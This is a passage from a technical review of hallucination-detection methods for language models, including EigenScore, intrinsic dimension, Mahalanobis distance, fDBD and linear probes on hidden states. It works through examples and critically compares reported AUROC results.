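The matrix $J$ subtracts from each vector the average of that vector's own numbers, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$. This is the same log determinant as in the hidden score, but each vector represents a whole answer instead of a token. Without the constant $\alpha$, set to 0.001, two identical answers would make the determinant zero, which has no logarithm. The formula in *INSIDE* does not specify the base of the logarithm, but the published scores fit base 10, which the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) also uses.

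Suppose three answers have vectors of length 1 after the subtraction. If the vectors are at right angles, every eigenvalue is 1.001 and the score is about 0. If two are identical and the third is at right angles to them, the eigenvalues are 2.001, 1.001 and 0.001, and the score is −0.90. If all three are identical, the eigenvalues are 3.001, 0.001 and 0.001, and the score is −1.84. Each answer that adds nothing new leaves an eigenvalue at 0.001, whose logarithm of −3 lowers the average.

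*INSIDE* gives real examples from LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta:

| Question | The model's answers | Eigenvalues above 0.001 | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which princes chose the Holy Roman Emperor? | "electors" every time (right) | 1 | −2.63 |
| Who has won the most Stanley Cups? | "the Detroit Red Wings" every time (wrong) | 1 | −2.63 |
| Who said "I will not go quietly into the night"? | Douglas MacArthur, Elvis Presley, Robin Williams and others (wrong) | 6 | −1.61 |
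| When did the Latin mass end? | 1969 in nine answers, 1965 in one | 6 | −1.59 |

The detector flagged scores above −1.74. It therefore flagged the scattered guesses about the quotation but passed the Red Wings answer, which was wrong because the Montreal Canadiens have won the most Stanley Cups. For the Red Wings answers, one eigenvalue is 5.23 and the other nine are 0.001, so the score is (0.72 − 27)/10, or −2.63. The calculation uses only how similar the answers are to each other, so it can't distinguish ten identical wrong answers from ten identical right ones.

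The last two rows suggest a different weakness, which is that EigenScore responds to wording as well as meaning. Nine of the ten answers about the Latin mass agree on the year, but some are a bare "1969" and others are full sentences, and the set scores slightly higher than one that includes both MacArthur and Elvis Presley. The test counted flagging this set as a success because the reference answer was "from 1967 onwards". EigenScore also gives a single score to the whole set, so it can't identify which answer is right when they disagree.

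Across three models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters and four sets of questions, EigenScore reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84. Lexical similarity, which measures the average word overlap between the answers and uses no hidden states, reached 0.71 to 0.83. EigenScore was clearly better on questions about a supplied passage. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with answers of mostly one or two words, the two methods performed equally well for two of the three models.

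Retests of INSIDE have been less favourable. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) obtained an average AUROC of 0.71 with Mistral 7B but only 0.55 with Llama 3.1 8B. In another retest, INSIDE scored near 0.50 on most datasets. The gap between the two models may be partly because Mistral tends to stop after one sentence, while Llama often continues until it reaches the length limit. For example, when asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, Llama began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes". The last token's hidden state then reflects the later text more than the answer. When Wang and colleagues cut every answer off after its first sentence, all the detectors they tested improved, with larger gains for Llama.

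Implementations of EigenScore also differ. By default, *OpenHalDet* averages the last layer's hidden states over all tokens, but *INSIDE* found that the last layer did much worse than the middle ones and that averaging did worse than using the last token. Poor reported results for EigenScore may therefore partly reflect a weaker implementation.

Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, tested whether right answers cluster more tightly than wrong ones. Ten open models of up to 32 billion parameters each answered 200 questions about recurring events 150 times, and a separate sentence encoder turned the answers into vectors. Right answers did lie closer together. This is partly to be expected, since a factual question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Ricco and colleagues also kept only questions that the model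 sometimes answered correctly, which excludes those it always gets wrong.

Generating the additional answers takes most of the time EigenScore needs. Computing the score from them takes about 0.06 seconds, and the basic method needs no stored data.

### Errors that the model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how the frequency of these repeated mistakes changes with model size. They call an error self-consistent if a model's preferred answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as small ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

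Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. On science and trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The second range is low almost by definition, because answers that all mean the same thing get the lowest possible entropy. Some right answers vary a little, so the detector often ranks a repeated error as safer than a right answer. Tan and colleagues did not test EigenScore, but it also misses repeated errors, as in the Red Wings example.

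Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random, makes right answers vary as well as wrong ones, and *INSIDE* reports that EigenScore's performance drops sharply at temperatures above 1. *INSIDE* instead proposes feature clipping, which limits unusually large or small activations while the model generates its answers. For each position in the vector, the method keeps a running record of values from 3,000 tokens and limits any value that falls in the top or bottom 0.2%. The idea is that extreme activations make the model overconfident, so limiting them should reveal its uncertainty.

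Clipping helps only a little, raising EigenScore's AUROC by about 0.01 in each of the four comparisons in *INSIDE*. When asked who sang on Pink Floyd's "The Great Gig in the Sky", LLaMA-7B named Freddie Mercury every time without clipping. With clipping, one answer correctly named Clare Torry, but the rest still named Mercury, and the score rose only from −2.63 to −2.38, well short of the threshold. In an example that *INSIDE* presents as a success, every answer to a question asking for the top five wine-producing states was "California" until clipping made the answers vary. California belongs on that list, so the example is poor evidence that clipping uncovers errors.

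A second model helps more, because models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues ran each answer through a second model and trained a probe on that model's hidden states. On self-consistent errors, a probe on the original model alone had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86, and combining the two probes raised them to 0.81 to 0.93. The method takes one pass through the second model instead of many new answers, but it requires labelled examples.

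### Local intrinsic dimension

Other detectors compare an answer with a collection of answers to different questions. The local intrinsic dimension of a point is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data around it spread out. One can estimate it by counting neighbours. If points are evenly spaced, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside when the points lie along a line, quadruples it when they lie on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by $2^m$ in $m$ dimensions.

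The Levina-Bickel estimator works backwards from the distances to the dimension. If $Q_1 \le Q_2 \le \dots \le Q_T$ are the distances from a point to its $T$ nearest neighbours, the estimate is:

$$\hat{m} = \left(\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\ln\frac{Q_T}{Q_j}\right)^{-1}$$

If an answer's three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, the two logarithms are ln 4 = 1.39 and ln 2 = 0.69. Their average is 1.04, so the estimated dimension is 1/1.04, or about 0.96. If the distances are 3, 3.5 and 4, the logarithms are 0.29 and 0.13, their average is 0.21, and the estimate is about 4.7. Neighbours at nearly equal distances imply a high dimension because most of a ball's volume is near its surface when the space has many dimensions.

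The estimate stays the same if all the distances are multiplied by 10, but changes if the same amount is added to each. For example, adding 100 to distances of 1, 2 and 4 raises the estimate from 0.96 to 41. An answer that is far from everything else is at a similar distance from all its neighbours, so it gets a high estimate even if the data around it have a simple shape.

In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) use this estimate to detect wrong answers. They compute it from the hidden state of each answer's last token and its 500 nearest neighbours among 2,000 answers from the same dataset, and treat a high estimate as a sign that the answer may be wrong. To choose a layer without labels, they add up the estimates at each layer and take the layer after the one with the highest total. The formula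 assumes that the points around an answer are evenly dense, so they refine it by repeating the calculation with different numbers of neighbours and extrapolating.

They argue that a truthful answer resembles human text, which has a relatively simple structure, while a false one mixes a human prompt with the model's own, more complex output. To test this, they asked Llama 2 7B who played the title role in the Flint films, gave it the first half of the correct answer and let it finish. At the last token, the estimate was 4.79 for the correct answer, James Coburn, and 6.98 for the mixed answer, "James Garner". This fits the hypothesis. However, the estimate for the model's own wrong answer, John Cusack, was only 5.05, close to that of the correct answer, and these are the errors a detector has to find.

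Averaged over four question-answering datasets, the refined method's AUROC was 0.746 with Llama 2 7B and 0.764 with Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.694 and 0.736 for semantic entropy. Taking the neighbours from another dataset made little difference, and AUROCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.77.

Those tests still ranked answers only within a single dataset. Ranking answers from mixed datasets would be harder. In a sample of 1,000 answers from each dataset, the intrinsic dimension estimates were 8.7 for right answers and 12.0 for wrong ones on TriviaQA, but 14.0 and 16.1 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. A typical right answer on CoQA therefore looks worse than a typical wrong one on TriviaQA. In a later test that pooled its data, intrinsic dimension scored 0.51 to 0.58. Even when they scored each dataset separately, Wang and colleagues got averages of only 0.53 with Llama 3.1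 8B and 0.56 with Mistral 7B.

The measure may also be less local than its name implies. Five hundred neighbours are a quarter of the collection, and Yin and colleagues found that performance kept improving as the number of neighbours approached the size of the dataset. This suggests that an answer's position relative to the entire collection matters at least as much as the shape of the data around it.

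Scoring an answer requires no additional generation, but the detector has to store the hidden states of the reference answers. For Llama 2 7B, 2,000 hidden states from one layer contain about 8.2 million numbers, or 16 megabytes at two bytes each. Someone also has to generate the reference answers first, and a different collection would give the same answer a different score. Because the formula uses only distances, it can't separate a true answer from a false one with similar distances to its neighbours, which could easily happen when two answers differ only in a year. It also penalises a correct answer that is unlike the reference answers.

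### Using intrinsic dimension to choose a layer

Wang and colleagues use intrinsic dimension more modestly, to decide where in the model to look. They estimate one value per layer for a whole dataset, using only the distances from each answer to its two nearest neighbours. This value typically peaks in the middle layers and often reaches a higher peak near the end. They suggest that the middle peak reflects abstract meaning and the later one surface wording, just before the model selects its next token.

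Their rule, First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension (FEPoID), scans from the first layer to the last and picks the layer at the first peak. It skips a peak if the dimension soon starts climbing again and keeps climbing to a higher value within the next seven layers. They then train a small neural network on labelled hidden states from the chosen layer to act as the detector.

Across five question-answering datasets, FEPoID's average AUROC was 0.725 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.853 with Mistral 7B. Choosing the layer with the highest dimension gave 0.684 and 0.807. The conventional approach, which trains a network at every layer and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out data, did about as well as FEPoID, with 0.725 and 0.846. FEPoID is faster, taking about 10 seconds for all 32 layers instead of 30 seconds, and it had a larger advantage on summaries. In the same experiment, the local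 version of intrinsic dimension barely beat guessing as a detector. Intrinsic dimension can apparently help find the layer that contains the information, but extracting it required labels.

### Distance from reference data

A third point of comparison is a large set of texts known to be ordinary for the model. The detector measures how far a new text lies from this set and flags it if the distance is large. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the fact that the reference set spreads more in some directions than in others. If $\mu$ is the average of the reference vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, the distance of a vector $x$ is:

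$$\text{MD}(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

Suppose the reference set has a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A point 5 units from the average in the first direction has a distance of 25/100, or 0.25, which is quite ordinary, while a point 5 units from the average in the second has a distance of 25.

*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) used Mahalanobis distance to detect user requests outside the range a system was built to handle. With RoBERTa, an earlier language model, this method did better than the competing methods on every dataset.

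Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, extended the method to models that write summaries and translations. They had seen a summariser trained on BBC articles respond to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". They average the hidden states of the input's tokens into one vector and those of the output's tokens into another. For each vector, they subtract its distance to a broad sample of web text from its distance to the training data. A positive result means the text is closer to general web text than to the training data.

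This relative distance is very good at detecting text from a different source. Applied to the output, it separated BBC articles from CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.96, and from informal stories and conversations with AUROCs above 0.99. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the tokens lower probability, had an AUROC of 0.42 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

Those figures concern where a text comes from, not the quality of the output. To test quality, Ren and colleagues had people rate summaries from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with the scores using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. When they merged the BBC articles with three other datasets, $\tau$ was 0.34 for the input distance and 0.39 for the output distance. Within the BBC articles, it was only 0.02 and 0.05, while perplexity reached 0.26. The distances were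 useful for finding datasets on which the model does badly, but they were almost unrelated to the quality of individual summaries within a dataset.

An unfamiliar input can still get a correct output. In the translation experiments, the input distance separated software texts from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but a translator that has seen few software texts could still translate "Click OK to continue" correctly. Conversely, a question about the Stanley Cup is ordinary sports trivia and the Detroit Red Wings are an ordinary answer, so neither would stand out from a reference set of sports trivia, even if that answer is wrong.

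What counts as unfamiliar isn't always clear. Ren and colleagues included legal texts as an out-of-domain source, but the input distance tended to rank them as more familiar than test data from the model's own domain, with an AUROC of 0.39. The legal texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated them well. In this case, the distance indicated translation quality better than the texts' origin did.

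Another limitation is that the formula describes the whole reference set with one average and one covariance matrix, as if it formed a single cluster. *Rainproof* (2022) points out that the hidden states of text generators form several clusters. Suppose half the reference points lie near −10 and half near 10. Their average is 0 and their variance is about 100, so a typical reference point has a distance of about 1. A new point at 0 has a distance of 0, so it looks ordinary even though no reference point is near it.

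The distance adds almost no computation for each new text. Building it requires running the model once over the reference set, which had 10,000 examples for summaries and 100,000 for translations. After that, only the average and the covariance matrix need storing, although the matrix has about 16.8 million entries for a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state. The input distance is fixed before the model writes anything, so it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

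### Out-of-distribution detection without stored data

A representative sample of a large language model's training data is hard to obtain. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, avoid needing one by using the model's output weights. They treat choosing a token as classification, with each token in the vocabulary as a class. A token's weight vector is its row in the matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits, and some models also add a constant to each logit. The space of hidden states therefore divides into regions, one for each token that can have the highest logit.

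Their better-performing score, fDBD, measures how far the hidden state is from the boundaries of its region. If $\hat{c}$ is the top token, $c$ is another token, $w$ denotes their weight vectors and $z$ is the hidden state, the distance to the boundary between them is:

$$\frac{\text{logit}_{\hat{c}} - \text{logit}_{c}}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}} - w_c \rVert}$$

Suppose the two logits are 12 and 9 and the weight vectors are 1.5 apart. The hidden state would have to move at least 3/1.5, or 2 units, before the second token's logit could exceed the first's. The method divides this distance by the length of $z$ (for models without the added constants), averages the result over the competing tokens, and then averages over all the tokens in the response. A low value means a small change in the hidden state would often have given a different token the highest logit.

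Liu and colleagues focus on reasoning tasks, in which the model writes out its steps. Repeated answers are hard to compare in these tasks because two correct solutions can use different steps. The table gives AUROCs for commonsense questions (CSQA), grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and algebra problems (AQuA). The version of fDBD shown uses the whole vocabulary, so it has no setting to tune on labelled answers.

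| Model | Dataset | Perplexity | Semantic entropy, three answers | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | CSQA | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AQuA | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CSQA | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AQuA | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

fDBD's improvement over perplexity is consistent but moderate. With Qwen3 32B, fDBD had AUROCs of 0.66, 0.81 and 0.65 on the three datasets, against 0.58, 0.77 and 0.54 for perplexity. The AQuA figures are uncertain by about 0.03 because the dataset has only 254 questions. Liu and colleagues say the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long. Three answers are few for semantic entropy, but increasing the number from 3 to 10 barely helped SelfCheckGPT, another method that compares repeated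 answers.

fDBD measures how narrowly the top token outscored the others, so it is closely related to token probabilities. It doesn't measure whether a text is unfamiliar, although it was designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues tried adding reference data to a simpler score, which compares the hidden state with the top token's weight vector. On CSQA with Llama 3.2 3B, this score had an AUROC of 0.63 when measured from the average hidden state of the training questions and 0.66 when measured from the origin, which requires no data.

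The method takes little compute because it needs only one response and no stored examples. It raised the time per token from 31.9 to 32.7 milliseconds. But a model that confidently writes a wrong number is far from any boundary, so that step is scored as safe. Averaging can also hide mistakes made when the model is hesitant. If 99 tokens in a solution score 0.05 and the token with the crucial error scores 0.01, the average drops only from 0.05 to 0.0496.

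## Directions and class averages learned from labelled answers

Label-free detectors rely on assumptions about wrong answers, such as that their hidden states spread more widely or lie far from those of ordinary text. With a few dozen answers marked right or wrong, a researcher can instead measure where each group's hidden states lie and check which group a new answer resembles. On answers supplied to the model, this usually works far better than label-free statistics, and a simple weighted sum matches much more elaborate designs. Results are weaker when a detector built from supplied answers is applied to answers the model wrote itself.

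### The mean shift and the nearer average

Suppose a researcher runs a model over a set of marked answers and keeps one hidden state for each, usually that of the last token at one layer. Let $\mu_R$ be the average hidden state of the right answers and $\mu_W$ that of the wrong ones. The mean shift is the difference between them, and the score of a new answer with hidden state $h$ is its projection onto that direction:

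$$\delta = \mu_W - \mu_R, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{\delta \cdot h}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

A high score is a sign that the answer may be wrong. Another option is to check which of the two averages is nearer. This comes to the same thing if the threshold for the projection is halfway between the averages, because

$$\lVert h-\mu_R\rVert^2 - \lVert h-\mu_W\rVert^2 = 2\,\delta\cdot h + \text{constant}$$

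and the constant is the same for every answer.

Here is an example with six answers whose hidden states have only two numbers:

| Answer | Hidden state | Projection onto the mean shift | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | (1, −2) | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong | (5, 2) | 5 | 3 |
| Right | (−2, −2) | −2 | 0 |
| Right | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Right | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |

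The wrong answers average (3, 0) and the right ones (0, 0), so the mean shift is (3, 0) and the projection is the first number. The projection correctly orders eight of the nine pairs of a wrong and a right answer, for an AUROC of 0.89. A new answer at (2, −1) has a projection of 2, past the midpoint of 1.5. It is also closer to the wrong answers' average (1.41 away) than to the right answers' average (2.24 away), so both rules flag it.

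Cho and colleagues turn the two distances into a confidence between 0 and 1 that the answer is right:

$$\text{conf}(h) = \frac{e^{-\lVert h-\mu_R\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert h-\mu_R\rVert}+e^{-\lVert h-\mu_W\rVert}}$$

The confidence for the new answer is 0.30, which is not a calibrated probability. If every hidden state were 10 times as large, the confidence would drop to 0.0003, although the new answer would still be nearer to the same class average.

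### Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression

The second number in the example takes the same values in both groups, so by itself it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But within each group it rises and falls with the first number, so subtracting it from the first cancels the variation they share. The difference, shown in the last column, is 3 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one, which raises AUROC from 0.89 to 1.

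Fisher's discriminant looks for such combinations. It multiplies the mean shift by the inverse of $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the hidden states within each group:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

This gives less weight to directions in which answers vary a lot for reasons unrelated to correctness. However, $\Sigma$ has millions of entries, which are difficult to estimate from a few thousand answers. The estimate may not have an inverse, and the estimate from the six answers above does not. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a simple matrix that weights all directions equally.

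Logistic regression avoids estimating $\Sigma$. It models the chance that an answer is wrong as

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

and chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make the given labels most probable. Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights. If the penalty is very strong, the weights point along the mean shift. A weaker penalty lets the classifier exploit correlations like the one in the example, but also lets it fit accidents of the training answers. All these methods compare a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers with a threshold, and only the choice of weights differs.

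### How much of the signal one direction carries

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) measured how well the single direction detects hallucinations. They used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and three datasets of supplied answers (TruthfulQA, HaluEval conversations with sound and fabricated replies, and FaithDial, which concerns whether replies are faithful to a source). They trained each detector on the last token's hidden states from four fifths of a dataset and tested it on the rest. The table gives average AUROCs over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

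| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the mean shift | 0.834 |
| Mean shift and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Fisher's discriminant with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without regularisation | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with strong regularisation | 0.952 |
| Classifier after removal of the mean shift | 0.499 |

The result in the last row is close to a mathematical necessity, so it is weak support for Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the mean shift dominates the signal, although it looks like their strongest evidence. Removing the mean shift gives both groups the same average, and a logistic regression trained on such groups sets all its weights to zero. This would happen even if the other directions were very useful in combination with the mean shift. In the worked example, the second number scores 0.5 alone but raises AUROC from 0.89 to 1 when combined with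 the first.

The gap between 0.834 and 0.952 is therefore more informative, because it shows that other directions contribute a good deal, apparently by cancelling variation unrelated to correctness. Fisher's discriminant with shrinkage cancels such variation and closes 73% of the gap. Lee and colleagues accordingly describe the mean shift as necessary but not sufficient.

Curved boundaries between the groups gave no benefit. Replacing logistic regression with a neural network of 256 units changed AUROC by at most 0.002 across the nine combinations. SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network, averaged 0.919, below regularised logistic regression. In a separate comparison on instruction-tuned models, strengthening the regularisation penalty raised logistic regression from 0.935 to 0.957. New methods often differ from their baselines by about this much, so a comparison with a poorly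 regularised probe is weak evidence for a new method.

Lee and colleagues also built twelve more elaborate detectors, including some that track how hidden states change across layers and some that convert hidden states into vocabulary scores. One only applies to transfer between datasets. The other eleven had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.890, all lower than that of plain logistic regression. Most were simplified designs made to test particular ideas, so these results do not show that every published method is worse than a plain probe.

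These results help explain why label-free statistics do so poorly on the same kind of data. The two averages are 1.2 to 1.7 standard deviations apart along the mean shift, but this direction accounts for less than 3% of the variance of the hidden states. A method that selects the directions of greatest variance can easily miss it. On TruthfulQA, a classifier restricted to the five directions of greatest variance had an AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.926 for one restricted to five directions chosen using the labels.

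The figures may be somewhat high because TruthfulQA has several answers per question, and answers to the same question could appear in both the training and test sets. Lee and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers across the two sets, but they do not say that they kept all answers to a question in the same set. Cho and colleagues did keep them together, and their probes still reached the AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 reported earlier.

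### How many dimensions and how many labels

To test how many directions a detector needs, Cho and colleagues trained probes on the first few directions found by partial least squares. This method picks directions one at a time so that an answer's position along each varies as closely as possible with its label. The first direction is the mean shift, computed after putting all the numbers on a common scale. For all eleven models, AUROC on TruthfulQA was highest with between two and eight directions. For Qwen2-7B, it rose from 0.828 with one direction to 0.896 with five, then fell to 0.843 with 32.

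The best number of directions depends partly on how many labels are available, because each additional direction has to be estimated from the same answers, so it does not show how many dimensions a model uses to represent correctness. Lee and colleagues found that a few directions chosen by partial least squares beat logistic regression on the whole hidden state with up to 200 labelled answers, but the whole hidden state was better with 500 or more. With all their data, two directions gave 0.910, five gave 0.941 and the whole hidden state gave 0.952. The remaining dimensions therefore carry useful information, but a detector needs more labels to benefit from it. Cho and colleagues do not know what the individual directions represent.

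Within an eight-dimensional subspace, classifying answers by the nearer class average did about as well as logistic regression, with differences of at most 0.02 for the nine models compared. Splitting each class into two or three clusters made the detector slightly worse for Qwen2-7B, which suggests that right answers form one cluster and wrong answers another. The shift between the two averages does not depend on the subspace. Using the averages of the whole hidden state, after putting its numbers on a common scale, gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.91. Choosing eight directions first added 0.057 on average.

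Averages can be estimated from few examples. The table shows how the nearest-average rule improved with the number of labelled answers.

| Labelled answers | GPT-2 | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | not tested |
| 10 | not tested | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 400 | not tested | 0.91 |

Cho and colleagues report that 25 labels are enough to reach 90% of the AUROC obtained on GPT-2 with the full data. Because guessing already scores 0.5, 25 labels provide only about 70% of the improvement over guessing that the full data provide.

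Labels improve detection much more on some questions than on others. When Qwen2-7B was prompted to judge whether TruthfulQA answers were correct, the probability it gave to "yes" scored only 0.48, against 0.93 for the nearest-average rule, which uses labels. The model has probably learned the misconceptions behind these questions, which would make its judgements unreliable. On science questions, commonsense questions and factual claims from three other datasets, the labels added little, since prompting the model scored 0.93 to 0.95 and the nearest-average rule scored 0.91 to 0.97.

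### Choosing a layer

The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of classifier. For Llama 3.1 8B, Cho and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.59 at the first layer, 0.92 at layer 16 of 32 and 0.87 at the last. Among models with at least 1 billion parameters, the best layer was between 46% and 75% of the way through the network. For the three GPT-2 models, the best layer was the last.

Lee and colleagues found that a broad band of layers works well. The middle layer, chosen without any search, averaged 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the best layer and 0.918 for the last. They also tried LayerMix, which tests a probe at every layer on held-out parts of the training data and averages the predictions of the five best. It reached 0.954, only 0.002 above the best single layer, so its main benefit is that it doesn't require knowing the best layer in advance. The middle layer is a reasonable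 default for someone with too few labels to compare layers.

The best layer is harder to choose in advance when models write the answers themselves. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) trained a separate logistic regression at each layer for each of the first three and last three tokens of generated answers. On questions about films, the best position for Mistral 7B was the first token at layer 14. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B it was near the end of the answer, in the middle layers for Llama and the final layers for Qwen. Using Mistral's best position for the other two models lowered AUROC by about 0.07. On Lee and colleagues' supplied answers, by contrast, the best layer for Qwen2.5 7B was layer 18 of 28. To handle this variation, Bar-Shalom and colleagues built ACT-ViT, a network that takes in all layers and tokens at once, much as an image classifier takes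 in pixels. It did better than ordinary probes across 15 combinations of model and dataset.

### Testing whether the model uses the direction

A probe can find a direction that correlates with correctness even if the model doesn't use that direction when generating text. Cho and colleagues ran three causal tests and explained that the tests address different questions.

Steering changes the hidden states while the model writes. Cho and colleagues learned a direction from 200 TruthfulQA questions, then added a multiple of it to every token's hidden state at one layer as Qwen2-7B answered the other 617:

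$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{w}$$

The model's error rate was 56% without steering. It rose to 61% with $\alpha$ at −5, which pushes towards the wrong answers, and fell to 52% with $\alpha$ at +5. The difference between these two settings was 9.1 percentage points, while steering along random and perpendicular directions changed the error rate by less than one point. This is evidence that the model's later layers respond to the direction. It does not show that the model normally uses the direction when generating text, or how many other directions matter.

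The result is less secure for some of the other models. Across the six models Cho and colleagues steered, the change ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. The smallest change was for Gemma 2 2B, where a perpendicular direction changed the error rate by 4.5 points the opposite way. With 617 questions, chance could easily produce a difference of 3 points. The scoring method is also crude because it counts an answer as correct if it shares more words with the reference list of right answers than with the list of wrong ones. Steering could therefore improve the score by changing the wording. In a separate experiment, Cho and colleagues found that a word-overlap judge and a language-model judge often disagreed about free-form answers, so they did not report a detection score for those answers.

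Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by steering Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions. Steering along the mean shift changed accuracy by 5.8 percentage points across the range tested. Steering along ten random directions left accuracy between 32% and 34%, and steering along the logistic regression's weights also had little effect. Those weights may partly serve to cancel unrelated variation, which helps detection but not steering. However, Lee and colleagues tested only one model and one dataset, and Cho and colleagues did get an effect by steering Qwen2-7B along a probe's weights.

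One test erases the correctness direction from the hidden states and measures how well a probe can still tell right answers from wrong ones. In all five models, AUROC fell from between 0.77 and 0.94 to about 0.5. A linear detector therefore needs the direction, but the model may not, because the test does not measure how erasure affects what the model writes. As with removing the mean shift, the result does not show how many directions are useful. Another procedure repeatedly trains a classifier and removes the direction of its weights. After 32 rounds, AUROC was still 0.58 to 0.75, because a classifier's weights need not point along the mean shift, so removing that direction can leave much of the shift in place.

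Distributed alignment search looks for a small set of directions that determines the prediction. It takes the hidden states of a right and a wrong answer, swaps their components along $k$ learned directions and checks whether the predictions swap too. Cho and colleagues trained it with different values of $k$ on five models and got the best results with one to five directions. They conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect.

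That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The search ran on stored hidden states and required a change in the classifier's prediction, not the language model's, so it measures how many directions the classifier needs. The peaks in AUROC are also shallow. For Llama 3.2 3B, AUROC was 0.943 with one direction, 0.944 with three and 0.935 with 32. Of the three tests, only steering provides evidence about the language model's behaviour.

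### Features based on change between layers

Several detectors use the change in hidden states from layer to layer instead of their position at one layer. One reason to do so is that an error might show up as an unusual path through the model. However, the change is just the difference between two hidden states, so a linear probe with access to both layers already has that information:

$$w\cdot\left(h^{(\ell+1)}-h^{(\ell)}\right) = w\cdot h^{(\ell+1)} - w\cdot h^{(\ell)}$$

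Features based on change could still help by compressing thousands of numbers into a few, or by capturing something nonlinear such as an angle.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, compare each layer's update to a token's hidden state with the layer's attention weights. They measure how strongly the update points towards the hidden state of each token in the context, convert the results into proportions, and compute how far these differ from the attention weights, averaged over heads. They take a small difference to mean that attention drove the update, and a large one to mean that the feed-forward block added its own information. They average the differences over tokens to get one number per layer, then train a small neural network on labelled examples to predict errors from these numbers.

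Across three models and four datasets, the ICR Probe had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84. It beat SAPLMA in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and its average advantage over all 12 was 0.025. In Lee and colleagues' tests, regularised logistic regression beat SAPLMA by 0.033, so the ICR Probe's advantage may exist only because SAPLMA is a weak baseline. Lee and colleagues also tested two versions of the ICR Probe and got AUROCs of 0.578 and 0.798. The second version used simpler measures of change instead of the comparison with attention, and they ran neither version on answers as the model was generating them, so these low scores don't show whether the ICR Probe's advantage is real.

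HalluShift (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025) measures how much hidden states and attention change over a fixed number of layers. It uses the cosine of the angle between the earlier and later states, and the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. A neural network combines these measures with token-level features such as the lowest token probability in the answer. On HaluEval, its accuracy was 0.88 for conversations, compared with 0.66 for an earlier classifier that used token probabilities. It was slightly worse for questions, at 0.92 against 0.95, and the two were nearly equal for summaries. This comparison suggests that internal features can add useful information to token probabilities, but it does not show that changes between layers add any to the hidden states themselves.

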